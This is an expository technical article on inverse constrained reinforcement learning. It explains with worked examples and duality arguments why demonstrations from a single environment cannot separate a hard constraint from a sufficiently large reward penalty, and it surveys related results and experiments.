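# Why demonstrations in a single environment cannot distinguish a hard constraint from a reward penalty

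## Demonstrations, rewards, constraints and penalties

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning for inferring goals from behaviour. An observer watches a person, animal or machine, called the expert, and assumes that its behaviour is optimal by its own standards, or close to it. The observer then infers a reward function, a numerical score for each situation and action that makes the observed behaviour come out best. In inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), a newer field, the observer makes the same assumption about the expert but treats the task's reward as known and infers a constraint, a rule about what must not happen during the task.

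Inferring constraints from demonstrations is useful in practice because people follow many unwritten rules. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of human drivers, who settle on an implicit speed limit and a minimum gap to other cars based on traffic, weather, the rules of the road and social norms. A self-driving car meant to match them has to infer those limits from recordings.

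Recordings show what drivers do, though, and drivers may avoid an action for reasons other than a rule. A hard constraint excludes a state or an action whatever the reward. A penalty subtracts a finite amount from the reward, so an expert will accept it when the gain is larger. A robot that mistakes a constraint for a penalty will violate the constraint when the reward is large enough, and one that makes the opposite mistake will refuse a small penalty even to avoid a large loss.

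The control theorist Rudolf Kalman posed the problem of inferring an objective from optimal behaviour in 1964, and Ng and Russell brought it to reinforcement learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Scobee and Sastry (2019) adapted it to infer constraints in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The set-up has changed little since. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) still assume a known reward, an unknown constraint that holds at every step, and demonstrations that maximise the reward while obeying the constraint.

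### Three routes

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a shortest-path problem in which the shortest path goes through a state, here x, and earns 10. The second shortest path avoids x and earns 9, and the expert always takes it. We call these routes A and B, and add a third, route C, which passes through another state y and earns 5.

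| Route | Passes through | Task reward | Expert's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | 10 | never |
| B | neither x nor y | 9 | always |
| C | y | 5 | never |

### Environment, policy and occupancy

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the example the transitions are certain, so turning onto route A always leads to x.

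The environment consists of all of this, held fixed. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the word for an MDP without its reward, because they want to find the reward. In constraint inference the observer already knows the task reward, so it is part of the environment.

A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. When the expert follows a policy, the result is a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, and a recorded trajectory is a demonstration. The discounted return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$. A policy's value is its expected return:

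$$J(\pi, r) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

An optimal policy has the highest value available. The figures 10, 9 and 5 are discounted returns for whole routes, so the optimal policy for the task reward alone takes route A. The observer has to explain why the expert does not take it.

It helps to describe a policy by where it spends its time. The discounted occupancy measure, in the form that Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, give it, is

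$$\omega_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi)$$

If we pick a random time, with earlier times more likely than later ones, $\omega_\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the expert is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at that time. Suppose each route has one stop between the start and the goal, the traveller stays at the goal forever, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. An expert who always takes B has occupancy 0.1 at the start, 0.09 at B's stop, 0.81 at the goal, and zero at x and y.

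The value of a policy is a weighted sum of these frequencies, $J(\pi,r) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\omega_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same under any reward. Dividing the occupancy of each action in a state by the state's total occupancy recovers the policy. If a state's total occupancy is zero, this division is undefined, and *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) leaves the policy there arbitrary. Trips along B therefore don't show what the expert would do if placed at x, or why the expert never goes there.

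### Costs, thresholds and the penalised reward

To express a rule, researchers add two things to the MDP and call the result a constrained MDP. The first is a cost function $c(s,a)$, a non-negative number for each state and action. The second is a threshold $\epsilon$. In the definition that Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use, the expert solves

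$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi, r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi, c) \le \epsilon$$

With $\epsilon = 0$ the constraint is hard. Costs are never negative, so their expected total can be zero only if the expert has zero probability of incurring a positive cost. A hard constraint on x is then a cost of 1 at x and 0 elsewhere, with a threshold of zero. Zhang and colleagues get the same kind of rule by requiring the constraint to hold at every time step with probability one.

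With $\epsilon > 0$ the constraint is soft. It limits the expected total cost to the threshold, so an expert may sometimes enter a costly state. For example, if x has a cost of 1, the threshold is 0.2 and costs are not discounted, the best policy takes route A on one trip in five and route B on the rest, for an average return of 9.2.

A constraint is binding if removing it would change the expert's behaviour. In the example, a ban on x would be binding, because without it the expert would switch to route A for the extra point. A ban on y would not be binding, because even without it the expert would not choose a route that earns only 5.

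The penalised reward drops the threshold and subtracts the cost directly:

$$r_\lambda(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, c(s,a)$$

The expert maximises $J(\pi, r_\lambda)$ with no constraint. The multiplier $\lambda$ converts cost into reward, and the penalty for one visit is the product $\lambda c$. Only this product affects behaviour, so a cost of 1 with a multiplier of 2 is equivalent to a cost of 2 with a multiplier of 1. With a penalty of 2 on x, route A nets 8, less than route B's 9.

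Constraints and penalties are also closely related in the algorithms. Researchers commonly solve the constrained problem through its Lagrangian dual, in which a solver searches for the best policy under $r - \lambda c$ while adjusting $\lambda$. Since this method enforces a constraint by penalising the reward, we should expect the two to produce the same behaviour in some cases.

### What the inverse methods take in and give back

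IRL takes a known environment without its reward function, and either the expert's policy or a set of trajectories. It returns a reward function that makes the behaviour optimal. Amin and Singh mention a psychologist who wants to know what motivates a mouse in a maze. The inputs are the maze and the mouse's path, and the output is the value of each location to the mouse.

ICRL takes demonstrations and an environment that includes its task reward, and returns a constraint, either as a cost function or as a set of forbidden state-action pairs. The task reward that the observer assumes is called the nominal reward. Scobee and Sastry either use a generic one, such as "minimize time to the goal", or learn it by ordinary IRL at a time when conditions are well understood. In one experiment, they learned a nominal reward from people walking across an empty space, then looked for the obstacle that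 explained how people walked later. Their constraints can exclude a state, an action or a feature of either. For instance, a general model of cars might allow speeds up to 500 km/h, while a particular road has a limit of 100 km/h.

The inference usually runs as a loop. In the three-route example, the observer first computes the best policy with no constraint, which takes route A. No demonstration contains route A, so the observer marks x as forbidden and computes again. The best policy now takes route B, as the expert does, so the loop stops before the observer considers state y. Marking x as forbidden relies on the reasoning that an expert who could have earned more and did not must have been unable or forbidden to. Zhang and colleagues use a version of this reasoning when they generate artificial trajectories that would earn more than the demonstrations and treat them as evidence of what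 the constraint excludes.

That "must" is unjustified, because a penalty would also have kept the expert off route A. Yue and colleagues treat the two readings as two kinds of solver for a single inference problem. One kind returns a cost function, which counts as a solution if the expert's policy is optimal under the resulting constraint. The other returns a reward correction, a term to add to the known reward, which counts as a solution if the expert's policy is optimal for the corrected reward with no constraint. Both kinds take the same inputs and differ in the form of answer the researcher asks for.

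### Experts who make mistakes

Real experts are not perfect optimisers, and most work on constraint inference allows for that with a model from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, from over 100,000 miles of GPS traces. In their model paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and a path with a higher reward is exponentially more likely. Scobee and Sastry add a term for constraints. In an environment without chance, their noisily optimal expert follows a trajectory $\xi$ with probability

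$$P(\xi) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{\beta R(\xi)}\, \mathbb{1}(\xi)$$

Here $R(\xi)$ is the return of the trajectory, and $\mathbb{1}(\xi)$ is 1 if the constraints permit it and 0 otherwise. $Z$ is the sum of $e^{\beta R}$ over all permitted trajectories, so the probabilities sum to one. The parameter $\beta$ sets how closely the expert follows the reward. At $\beta = 0$ the expert chooses at random among permitted trajectories, and as $\beta$ grows the expert approaches a perfect optimiser.

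With $\beta = 1$ and no constraint, the expert chooses route A on about 73 per cent of trips, B on 27 per cent and C on about 0.5 per cent. With a ban on x, route A drops out of the sum, B rises to 98 per cent and C to just under 2 per cent.

Other researchers put the noise into each action instead of the whole path, which can change the probabilities of the paths. Ziebart and colleagues draw a network with three equally good paths, two of which share their first stretch. Noise over whole paths gives each path a probability of one third. Noise over actions gives the separate path one half and the other two one quarter each. Routes A, B and C all split at the start, so each has the same probability under both models.

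### What "cannot distinguish" means

An observer cannot distinguish two hypotheses when both predict the same behaviour. The claim is stronger than a complaint about small samples. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, put it in terms of rewards: if two reward functions induce exactly the same expert behaviour, no amount of demonstrations can separate them. Bayes' rule shows why. For hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and data $D$,

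$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid D)}{P(H_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid H_1)}{P(D \mid H_2)} \cdot \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

If both hypotheses give every possible record the same probability, the first fraction on the right is 1 however many trips are recorded, so the observer's odds don't change. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use the term "feasible set" for the equally plausible rewards that remain.

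For a perfectly optimal expert, a ban on x and a penalty of 2 on x are such a pair, since both predict route B on every trip. For a noisily optimal expert, the match is only approximate, because route A has some probability under a finite penalty and none under a ban. A single trip through x would therefore refute the ban, but no number of trips along B can refute a large enough penalty.

Some ambiguity of this sort is harmless. Amin and Singh point out that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to each, changes no decision in any environment. They call this representational unidentifiability. They use experimental unidentifiability for rewards that fit the behaviour seen so far but would produce different behaviour in another environment. They discuss only rewards, but the ambiguity between the ban and the penalty is also experimental. An observer who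 only wants to copy the expert in the same environment can pick either. The choice begins to matter when the rewards change, and Liu and colleagues' survey constructs a changed environment in which the two lead to different routes.

The expert's record has no visits to x or y. Suppose that 10, 9 and 5 are what the routes are worth to the expert. The expert gives up one point on every trip by avoiding x, which either a ban or any penalty above 1 would explain. Avoiding y gives up nothing, because route C is worth four points less than B and the expert would skip it even with no objection to y. A ban on y or a heavy penalty would therefore leave the record unchanged. The observer has only trips along B and three numbers from which to decide whether x is banned or just penalized, and whether there is any rule about y.

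## Constructing a penalty that reproduces a constrained expert

In the three-route example, any penalty above 1 on x produces the same behaviour as the ban. More generally, for nearly every expert that maximises the task reward subject to a limit on cost, there is a multiplier λ for which the same behaviour also maximises the penalised reward r − λc without the limit. The exceptions come from particular steps in the proof.

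### The constrained problem as a linear programme

The expected return is a complicated function of a policy's action probabilities, because an early choice changes which states come later. As a function of the occupancy measure it is just a weighted sum, so it is easier to search over occupancy measures than over policies. In a finite environment, a list of non-negative numbers $\omega(s,a)$ is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when it satisfies a flow equation for every state $s'$:

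$$\sum_{a}\omega(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu_0(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\omega(s,a)$$

Here $\mu_0(s')$ is the probability that a trip starts in $s'$. The left side is the share of time the expert spends in $s'$, and the right side adds up the contributions from each way of getting there. For the expert on route B, the occupancy at B's stop is 0.9 times the occupancy of 0.1 at the start, or 0.09.

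Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use these equations to turn the constrained problem into a linear programme, which means maximising a linear function under linear equations and inequalities:

$$\max_{\omega\ge 0}\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\omega(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\omega(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le\epsilon$$

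together with the flow equations.

Without the cost limit, the occupancy measures form a polytope, a shape with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies (policies that always take the same action in a given state). In the example, the polytope is a triangle with corners A, B and C, and every other point is a mixture of routes. A linear function over a polytope has a maximum at a corner, so an unconstrained problem always has a deterministic optimal policy.

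The cost limit cuts the polytope, which can create new corners. If at most 20 per cent of trips may go through x, there is a new corner at 20 per cent A and 80 per cent B, which is the constrained optimum. If no trip may go through x, only the edge from B to C remains, and its two ends were already corners. A hard constraint never creates new corners, because costs are never negative and zero is the lowest possible total. Hard constraints are therefore easier to imitate with a penalty than soft ones.

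### The Lagrangian argument

The Lagrangian replaces the limit with a charge for exceeding it and a credit for staying below it:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi,r) - \lambda\,\big(J(\pi,c)-\epsilon\big) = J(\pi,r_\lambda) + \lambda\epsilon$$

The term $\lambda\epsilon$ is the same for every policy, so a policy that maximises the Lagrangian also maximises the penalised reward. Let $d(\lambda)$ be the largest value of the Lagrangian over all policies, and let $P^*$ be the highest return among policies that respect the limit. These policies have $J(\pi,c)-\epsilon\le 0$, so for every $\lambda\ge 0$ their Lagrangian is at least as large as their return. Therefore $d(\lambda)\ge P^*$.

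Strong duality, or a zero duality gap, means that the smallest value of $d$ equals $P^*$. Suppose that some multiplier $\lambda^*$ reaches this value. Then for the constrained expert $\pi_E$,

$$P^* = J(\pi_E,r)\;\le\; L(\pi_E,\lambda^*)\;\le\; d(\lambda^*) = P^*$$

The first and last quantities are equal, so all four are equal. Since $L(\pi_E,\lambda^*)=d(\lambda^*)$, the expert maximises the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$ and therefore the penalised reward. Since $J(\pi_E,r)=L(\pi_E,\lambda^*)$, we also get $\lambda^*(J(\pi_E,c)-\epsilon)=0$. This property, called complementary slackness, means that either the expert uses the whole cost allowance or the multiplier is zero.

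With a cost of 1 at x and a threshold of 0.2, $d(\lambda)$ is the larger of $10-\lambda$ and 9, plus $0.2\lambda$. It falls until λ reaches 1 and then rises, so its minimum is 9.2, the constrained expert's return.

In a finite environment, the multiplier exists whenever some policy meets the limit, because strong duality holds for every linear programme with a finite optimum. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) extends the result to continuous states and actions. It assumes bounded rewards and Slater's condition, which requires a policy that satisfies every constraint with room to spare.

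Their proof treats the best achievable return as a function of the limits. Averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different limits gives the occupancy measure of a third policy, which earns the average of the two returns and meets the average of the two limits. The best return is therefore concave in the limit, and the multiplier is its slope. In the example, the best return is $9+\epsilon$ for a threshold $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, so the slope is 1.

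### Hard constraints in finite environments

Hard constraints in a finite environment don't need any duality theory. Let $V$ be the return of the expert, who earns the most among policies with zero cost. There are finitely many deterministic policies. For each one that violates the constraint, compute its extra reward per unit of cost:

$$\rho(\pi)=\frac{J(\pi,r)-V}{J(\pi,c)}$$

Let Λ be the largest of these ratios, or zero if they are all negative. For any multiplier $\lambda\ge\Lambda$, every deterministic policy that violates the constraint has a penalised return of at most $V$. A deterministic policy that satisfies the constraint has no penalty, and its return is also at most $V$. Some deterministic policy is optimal for the penalised reward, so no policy has a penalised return above $V$. The expert's penalised return is exactly $V$, so the expert is optimal.

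If λ is strictly larger than Λ, every violating deterministic policy has a penalised value below $V$. An optimal randomised policy is a mixture of optimal deterministic ones, so it can't include a violating one either. The penalised reward and the hard constraint therefore have exactly the same optimal policies, and an observer who knew all of them still couldn't tell which was in force.

In the example, only route A violates the ban on x, and its ratio is 1, so A and B tie when the penalty takes exactly 1 off A's return. If costs are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step and x is one step from the start, a visit adds 0.9 to the total cost, so the multiplier must be about 1.11 to reduce A's return by 1.

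To find Λ we need the value of every deterministic policy. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning, who want agents to avoid unsafe states without solving a constrained problem, have found sufficient penalties from cruder information. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) describes an environment in which an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there forever and receives −C at every step. If a mistake leads to an unsafe state within at most $H^*$ steps, the best that can follow a mistake is the maximum reward for $H^*$ steps and −C after that. The worst that can follow a safe action is the minimum reward forever. Comparing the two gives

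$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, C must exceed about 1.9 when $H^*$ is 10 and about 193 when it is 50. The required penalty grows quickly with $H^*$ because discounting shrinks later penalties more.

In other work, too, the size of the penalty needed depends on the environment. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) relates it to discounting, the dynamics and the shape of the reward. *ROSARL* (2023) gives a threshold above which any penalty makes the optimal policy minimise its chance of reaching an unsafe state. That threshold depends on the environment's diameter (roughly, how long it takes to cross) and its controllability (roughly, how much the agent's actions affect where it ends up). In a test on a chain of states with random movement, a penalty based on the diameter alone was the worst choice.

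The result in *ROSARL* is about minimising the chance of harm, and that minimum may not be zero. If random events can push an agent into an unsafe state whatever it does, the penalised problem still has a solution, but the constrained problem has none because no policy satisfies the hard constraint.

Any penalty above the threshold works equally well once an agent has found its optimal policy, but *Safe Value Functions* warns that very large penalties can lead to poor exploration during learning. The lack of an upper limit matters more to an observer, because recorded trips along B are equally consistent with a penalty of 2 and a penalty of 2,000.

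### Slater's condition at a threshold of zero

Hard constraints can't satisfy Slater's condition, because costs are never negative and so no policy has a total cost below zero. Yue and colleagues cite Paternain and colleagues' theorem together with Slater's condition, so under their own definitions the theorem covers only soft constraints. Liu and colleagues' survey cites the theorem without the condition.

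This gap does not matter in finite environments, as the elementary proof shows. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that most of their results need only a weaker condition, because linear inequalities define their feasible set.

In the finite case, Slater's condition adds a bound on the multiplier. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) includes a lemma that, for returns between 0 and 1, the best multiplier $\lambda^*$ is at most $1/\varphi$ if some policy satisfies the constraint with margin $\varphi$. This holds because that policy's Lagrangian is its return plus at least $\lambda^*\varphi$, and no Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$ can exceed $P^*$. So $\lambda^*\varphi$ is at most $P^*$ minus the policy's return, which is at most 1. With a margin of zero, the lemma gives no bound.

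In the three-route example, a threshold of 0.2 gives a soft constraint, and the only multiplier that works is 1. A threshold of zero gives a hard constraint, and $d(\lambda)$ is the larger of $10-\lambda$ and 9. It equals 9 for every λ from 1 upwards, so infinitely many penalties imitate the hard constraint.

### A continuous case in which every multiplier fails

The elementary proof takes the largest of finitely many ratios. With infinitely many options, the ratios may be unbounded, and then no finite multiplier is enough.

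Suppose that an agent picks a number u between 0 and 1, receives a reward of √u, and incurs a cost of u. The threshold is zero, so the constrained agent must pick u = 0. The extra reward per unit of cost is √u/u = 1/√u, which grows without limit as u approaches zero. Under a multiplier λ the agent maximises √u − λu. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{u}}=\lambda,\qquad u=\frac{1}{4\lambda^2}$$

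for any λ of at least 1/2. This is 0.0025 for a multiplier of 10 and 0.000025 for a multiplier of 100, and it never reaches zero. The penalised optimum is worth 1/(4λ), which approaches the constrained optimum of zero as λ grows, so the duality gap is zero. The Lagrangian argument breaks down because no particular multiplier reaches the limit.

A soft constraint on the same agent does have a multiplier. With a threshold of ε, the agent picks u = ε and the matching multiplier is 1/(2√ε), which is 5 for ε = 0.01 and 50 for ε = 0.0001.

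The failure comes from making the penalty proportional to u. If the agent instead receives a fixed penalty of 1 for any u above zero, it gets √u − 1, which is never positive, so u = 0 is optimal. It ties with u = 1 at this penalty and is the only optimum at any larger one. Both cost functions express the same rule, since each is zero only at u = 0.

A similar problem arises if the penalty is a smooth function of the violation. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, notes that quadratic penalties typically match the constrained problem only as their coefficient goes to infinity, and that only certain penalties with a kink or jump can match it exactly with a finite coefficient.

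This happens even in the three-route example. Let p be the share of trips through x, and let the penalty be quadratic, ρp². The average return is then 9 + p − ρp², which is highest at p = 1/(2ρ). With ρ = 5, the expert still takes route A on one trip in ten. The linear penalty avoids this because it subtracts the same amount for each trip through x, however rare those trips are.

These exceptions are little help to an observer. They rule out only penalties of a particular shape, so an observer who doesn't know the shape can't exclude a fixed penalty. Even with the proportional penalty, a multiplier of 100 puts the agent 0.000025 from zero, which few recordings could detect.

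### Also optimal, or the only optimum

The Lagrangian argument proves that the constrained expert is optimal for the penalised reward, but other policies may be equally good, including some that break the constraint. If the constraint is hard and the environment is finite, a slightly larger penalty makes the policies that break it suboptimal. With a soft constraint, there may be no way to rule them out.

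Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a minimal example with one state and two actions. The first action earns 0, the second earns 1, and the agent may take the second at most three quarters of the time. The optimal policy under this constraint takes it exactly three quarters of the time. If the constraint is replaced by a penalty of λ on the second action, the agent always takes that action when λ is below 1 and never takes it when λ is above 1. At λ = 1 both actions earn 0, so every policy is optimal, including one that takes the second action every time.

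This happens because the constraint cut the original polytope and created a new corner. A linear reward with a single best policy has its optimum at a corner of the original polytope. A policy that randomises lies between those corners, so it can be optimal only if it ties with other policies.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same obstacle in a more practical task. An agent moves between a base and two regions it must monitor. From the base it must go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. The solution is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability, so that the agent spends a third of its time in each place.

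No fixed weighting of the rewards makes this policy the only optimal one. If the weights on both regions are below 1 (the weight of the base), the agent spends half its time at the base. If one region's weight is above 1 and larger than the other's, the agent stays there forever. If both weights are 1, every place gives the same reward and every policy is optimal. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such ties to be widespread, because constrained problems often have randomised solutions, while unconstrained ones always have a deterministic solution.

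They fix this by letting the weights change while the agent acts. The weight on a region rises while the agent is behind on its quota and falls when it is ahead, so it reflects the past shortfall. In their simulation, the policy at one region switched between always leaving and always staying. Neither policy met the requirements alone, but overall the agent spent exactly a third of its time in the region. They prove that this procedure satisfies the requirements in the long run and earns nearly the best possible reward, and that the gap shrinks as the weight updates get smaller. A penalty that depends on the past can therefore reproduce the long-run behaviour that a constant penalty can't.

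Ties give an observer some evidence about soft constraints. Suppose a perfectly optimal expert takes an action three quarters of the time over a very long record. A constant penalty can explain this only if it exactly equals the action's extra reward, and even then it doesn't explain why the fraction is three quarters. A limit of three quarters explains it directly. The expert on route B provides no such evidence, because a hard constraint produces a deterministic policy that any large enough penalty also produces.

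The evidence for a soft constraint disappears if the expert is noisy. One way to model noise is to add an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over several actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that under any strictly convex regularisation, such as this bonus, the constrained and penalised problems have the same unique solution if Slater's condition holds.

In the two-action example with an entropy bonus of weight 0.5, an agent without a limit takes the second action 88 per cent of the time, so a limit of 75 per cent is binding. With a penalty of λ instead, the odds of taking the second action are $e^{(1-\lambda)/0.5}$ to 1. Odds of 3 to 1 require $(1-\lambda)/0.5=\ln 3$, so λ is about 0.45. At this penalty, the agent's only optimal policy is to take the second action exactly 75 per cent of the time.

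Noise has the opposite effect on hard constraints, because the penalty then reproduces the constrained expert only approximately, though the difference can be small. With β = 1 and a penalty of 10 on x, the noisily optimal expert takes route A on about one trip in 8,250, so an observer of 100 trips has a 99 per cent chance of seeing none through x.

Each trip that avoids x slightly favours the ban, but it takes about 5,700 such trips in a row to double the odds of a ban relative to a penalty of 10. For a penalty of 20, it takes about 126 million.

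### When constraint inference becomes ordinary IRL

If a penalty can reproduce a constrained expert, an algorithm that looks for a constraint might just as well look for a penalty. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the two searches are the same under a condition on the cost functions that the algorithm considers. They start from a common formulation of ICRL as a three-level problem:

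$$\max_{c}\;\max_{\lambda>0}\;\min_{\pi}\;J(\pi_E,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,r-\lambda c)$$

The innermost step finds the best policy under the current penalised reward, so the expression measures how far the expert falls short of that policy. The outer steps search for a cost function and a multiplier that minimise this shortfall. When the shortfall is zero, the expert is optimal for the penalised reward. The threshold doesn't appear in this expression.

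Only the product λc matters, so a separate search for λ is unnecessary if the set of candidate cost functions contains λc for every candidate c and every λ ≥ 0. Hugessen and colleagues meet this condition by requiring the set to be a convex cone. Setting λ to 1 in the three-level problem gives the two-level problem with r − c, so the three-level optimum is at least as high as the two-level one. Conversely, each pair of c and λ in the three-level problem corresponds to the single candidate λc in the two-level problem, so the two-level optimum is at least as high as the three-level one, and the two are equal.

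They then prove a stronger result for candidates that are linear combinations of fixed features. Any correction to the known reward that IRL finds among these candidates also solves the ICRL problem. The proof uses a minimax theorem to swap the maximisation over costs and the minimisation over policies. Linear combinations include negative costs, which would reward the agent for visiting a state, so the result covers more than penalties.

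Earlier ICRL methods violated the condition by passing the cost through a sigmoid, which keeps it between 0 and 1. In the three-route example, the cost at x would stay below 1, so r − c would leave route A slightly ahead, and the algorithm would need a separate multiplier to keep the expert off it. Hugessen and colleagues let the cost grow beyond 1. Their basic version clips it between 0 and 20, which technically violates the condition too but works as long as no state requires a penalty above 20. Their preferred version has no upper limit and adds a term that keeps the cost low in the states the expert visits.

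They tested these methods on the benchmark by Liu, Luo and colleagues, which has five simulated robots (Ant, Half Cheetah, Walker 2D, Swimmer and Inverted Pendulum). Most of its constraints restrict the robot's horizontal position. They trained each method for five million steps with five random seeds. They measured the reward earned before the first violation and the share of episodes with any violation, and compared the methods on the interquartile mean, median, mean and optimality gap of each measure.

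| Comparison | Reward before first violation | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic IRL against standard ICRL | generally better, not always significantly | significantly better on 3 of 4 statistics |
| Improved IRL against standard ICRL | significantly better on 4 of 4 | significantly better on 3 of 4 |

The improved version adds three things to the basic one: the term that keeps costs low for the expert, separate value estimates for reward and cost, and periodic resets of the policy network's last layer. The first made the biggest difference.

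Earlier experiments had suggested that ICRL works better than IRL on flawed demonstrations. Hugessen and colleagues tested this on Half Cheetah, using sets of demonstrations in which 20, 50 or 80 per cent broke the constraint. The improved IRL method got more reward than standard ICRL in all three cases, though the difference was significant only at 20 per cent. Both methods kept violations near zero, while an older IRL method got no reward before its first violation.

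Hugessen and colleagues trained their policies with the SAC algorithm, while the standard ICRL results came from PPO, so the two sets of results are not fully comparable. Their attempt to rebuild the ICRL method with SAC performed poorly, and results varied a lot between seeds. They conclude that IRL can compete with ICRL, but not that it is always better. That is enough here, because methods that learned only a penalty still imitated experts who obeyed constraints.

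*Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a follow-up post, describes a test in Duckietown, a small-scale robotics environment for autonomous driving. The task reward was speed, and the algorithm used recordings of a scripted expert to learn a penalty for leaving the right-hand lane. On a large loop, the policy with the learned penalty spent nearly twice as much time in its lane as one trained on speed alone, but the penalty did not fully reproduce the rule. A policy trained on a hand-designed reward left the lane less often, though it hardly moved forward.

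*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) repeats the reduction to IRL but limits it to learning from a single task. Hugessen and colleagues themselves say the learned cost equals ICRL's up to a constant factor, and that using it as a constraint in a new task requires a new multiplier.

Yue and colleagues derived upper bounds on the number of environment samples needed to learn a reward correction and to learn a cost function. Leaving other constants aside, the bound for the reward correction is smaller by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², or 100 when γ is 0.9. They also show that the learned correction can fail to keep a policy safe when the environment changes.

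## Listing the explanations of an avoided state

So far the observer has known what each route is worth. Suppose instead that the observer has only a map of the roads and recordings of a traveller who always takes route B. Without the figures 10, 9 and 5, the observer can't tell whether the traveller gives up anything by avoiding x.

### Reasons to stay away from x

At least five kinds of explanation fit the recordings:

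- **Prohibition.** x is private land, and the traveller won't trespass for any gain.
- **Penalty.** There is a toll at x, which the traveller would pay if the gain were large enough.
- **Too little reward at x.** The road through x is slow and dull.
- **A better route elsewhere.** The traveller likes x well enough but likes B's stop more.
- **An obstacle missing from the observer's model.** The bridge to x has collapsed, and the observer's map still shows it.

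Some of these explanations are hard to separate even in theory. A penalty is a deduction from some baseline, so an observer who doesn't know the baseline can't tell a route worth 10 with a penalty of 2 from a route worth 8. A low reward at x and a high reward at B's stop are also interchangeable here, because only the difference in total reward between the routes affects the choice.

An obstacle missing from the model differs from the other explanations because it has nothing to do with what the traveller wants. In Scobee and Sastry's walking experiment, 16 volunteers crossed a floor divided into one-foot squares and walked around an object that the model of the room left out. The algorithm explained the detour by marking squares as constrained. Its output would have been the same if the floor had been clear and someone had told the volunteers to keep off those squares.

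A person can also fail to choose an option because they never noticed it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging and overlooks a cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

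In another simulation, a person considered only paths ending at a goal and therefore took a long path through lava. The robot inferred the reward as if the person had also considered and rejected a path that avoided the lava. Its estimate was badly wrong, and the resulting policy earned 0.666 less reward than one based on the correct set of options.

Freedman and colleagues note that such a mistake is easy to detect when the person does something the robot believed impossible. With a collapsed bridge, the observer never sees this happen, because every road the traveller can still use is also on the observer's map.

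### Complete hypotheses for route B

A complete hypothesis consists of a reward for every route and the set of routes the traveller may use. Each of the following hypotheses makes route B optimal.

| Hypothesis | Return of A | Return of B | Return of C | Restriction | Optimal routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on x | 10 | 9 | 5 | x forbidden | B |
| Penalty of 2 on x | 8 | 9 | 5 | none | B |
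| Little reward at x | 3 | 9 | 5 | none | B |
| More reward at B's stop | 10 | 12 | 5 | none | B |
| Collapsed bridge | 10 | 9 | 5 | no road to x | B |
| Constant reward | 9 | 9 | 9 | none | A, B and C |
| Constant reward, two bans | 9 | 9 | 9 | x and y forbidden | B |

Suppose the constant reward gives the traveller 0.9 at every step, wherever they are. With a discount factor of 0.9, every route returns 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, so every policy is optimal, including always taking B.

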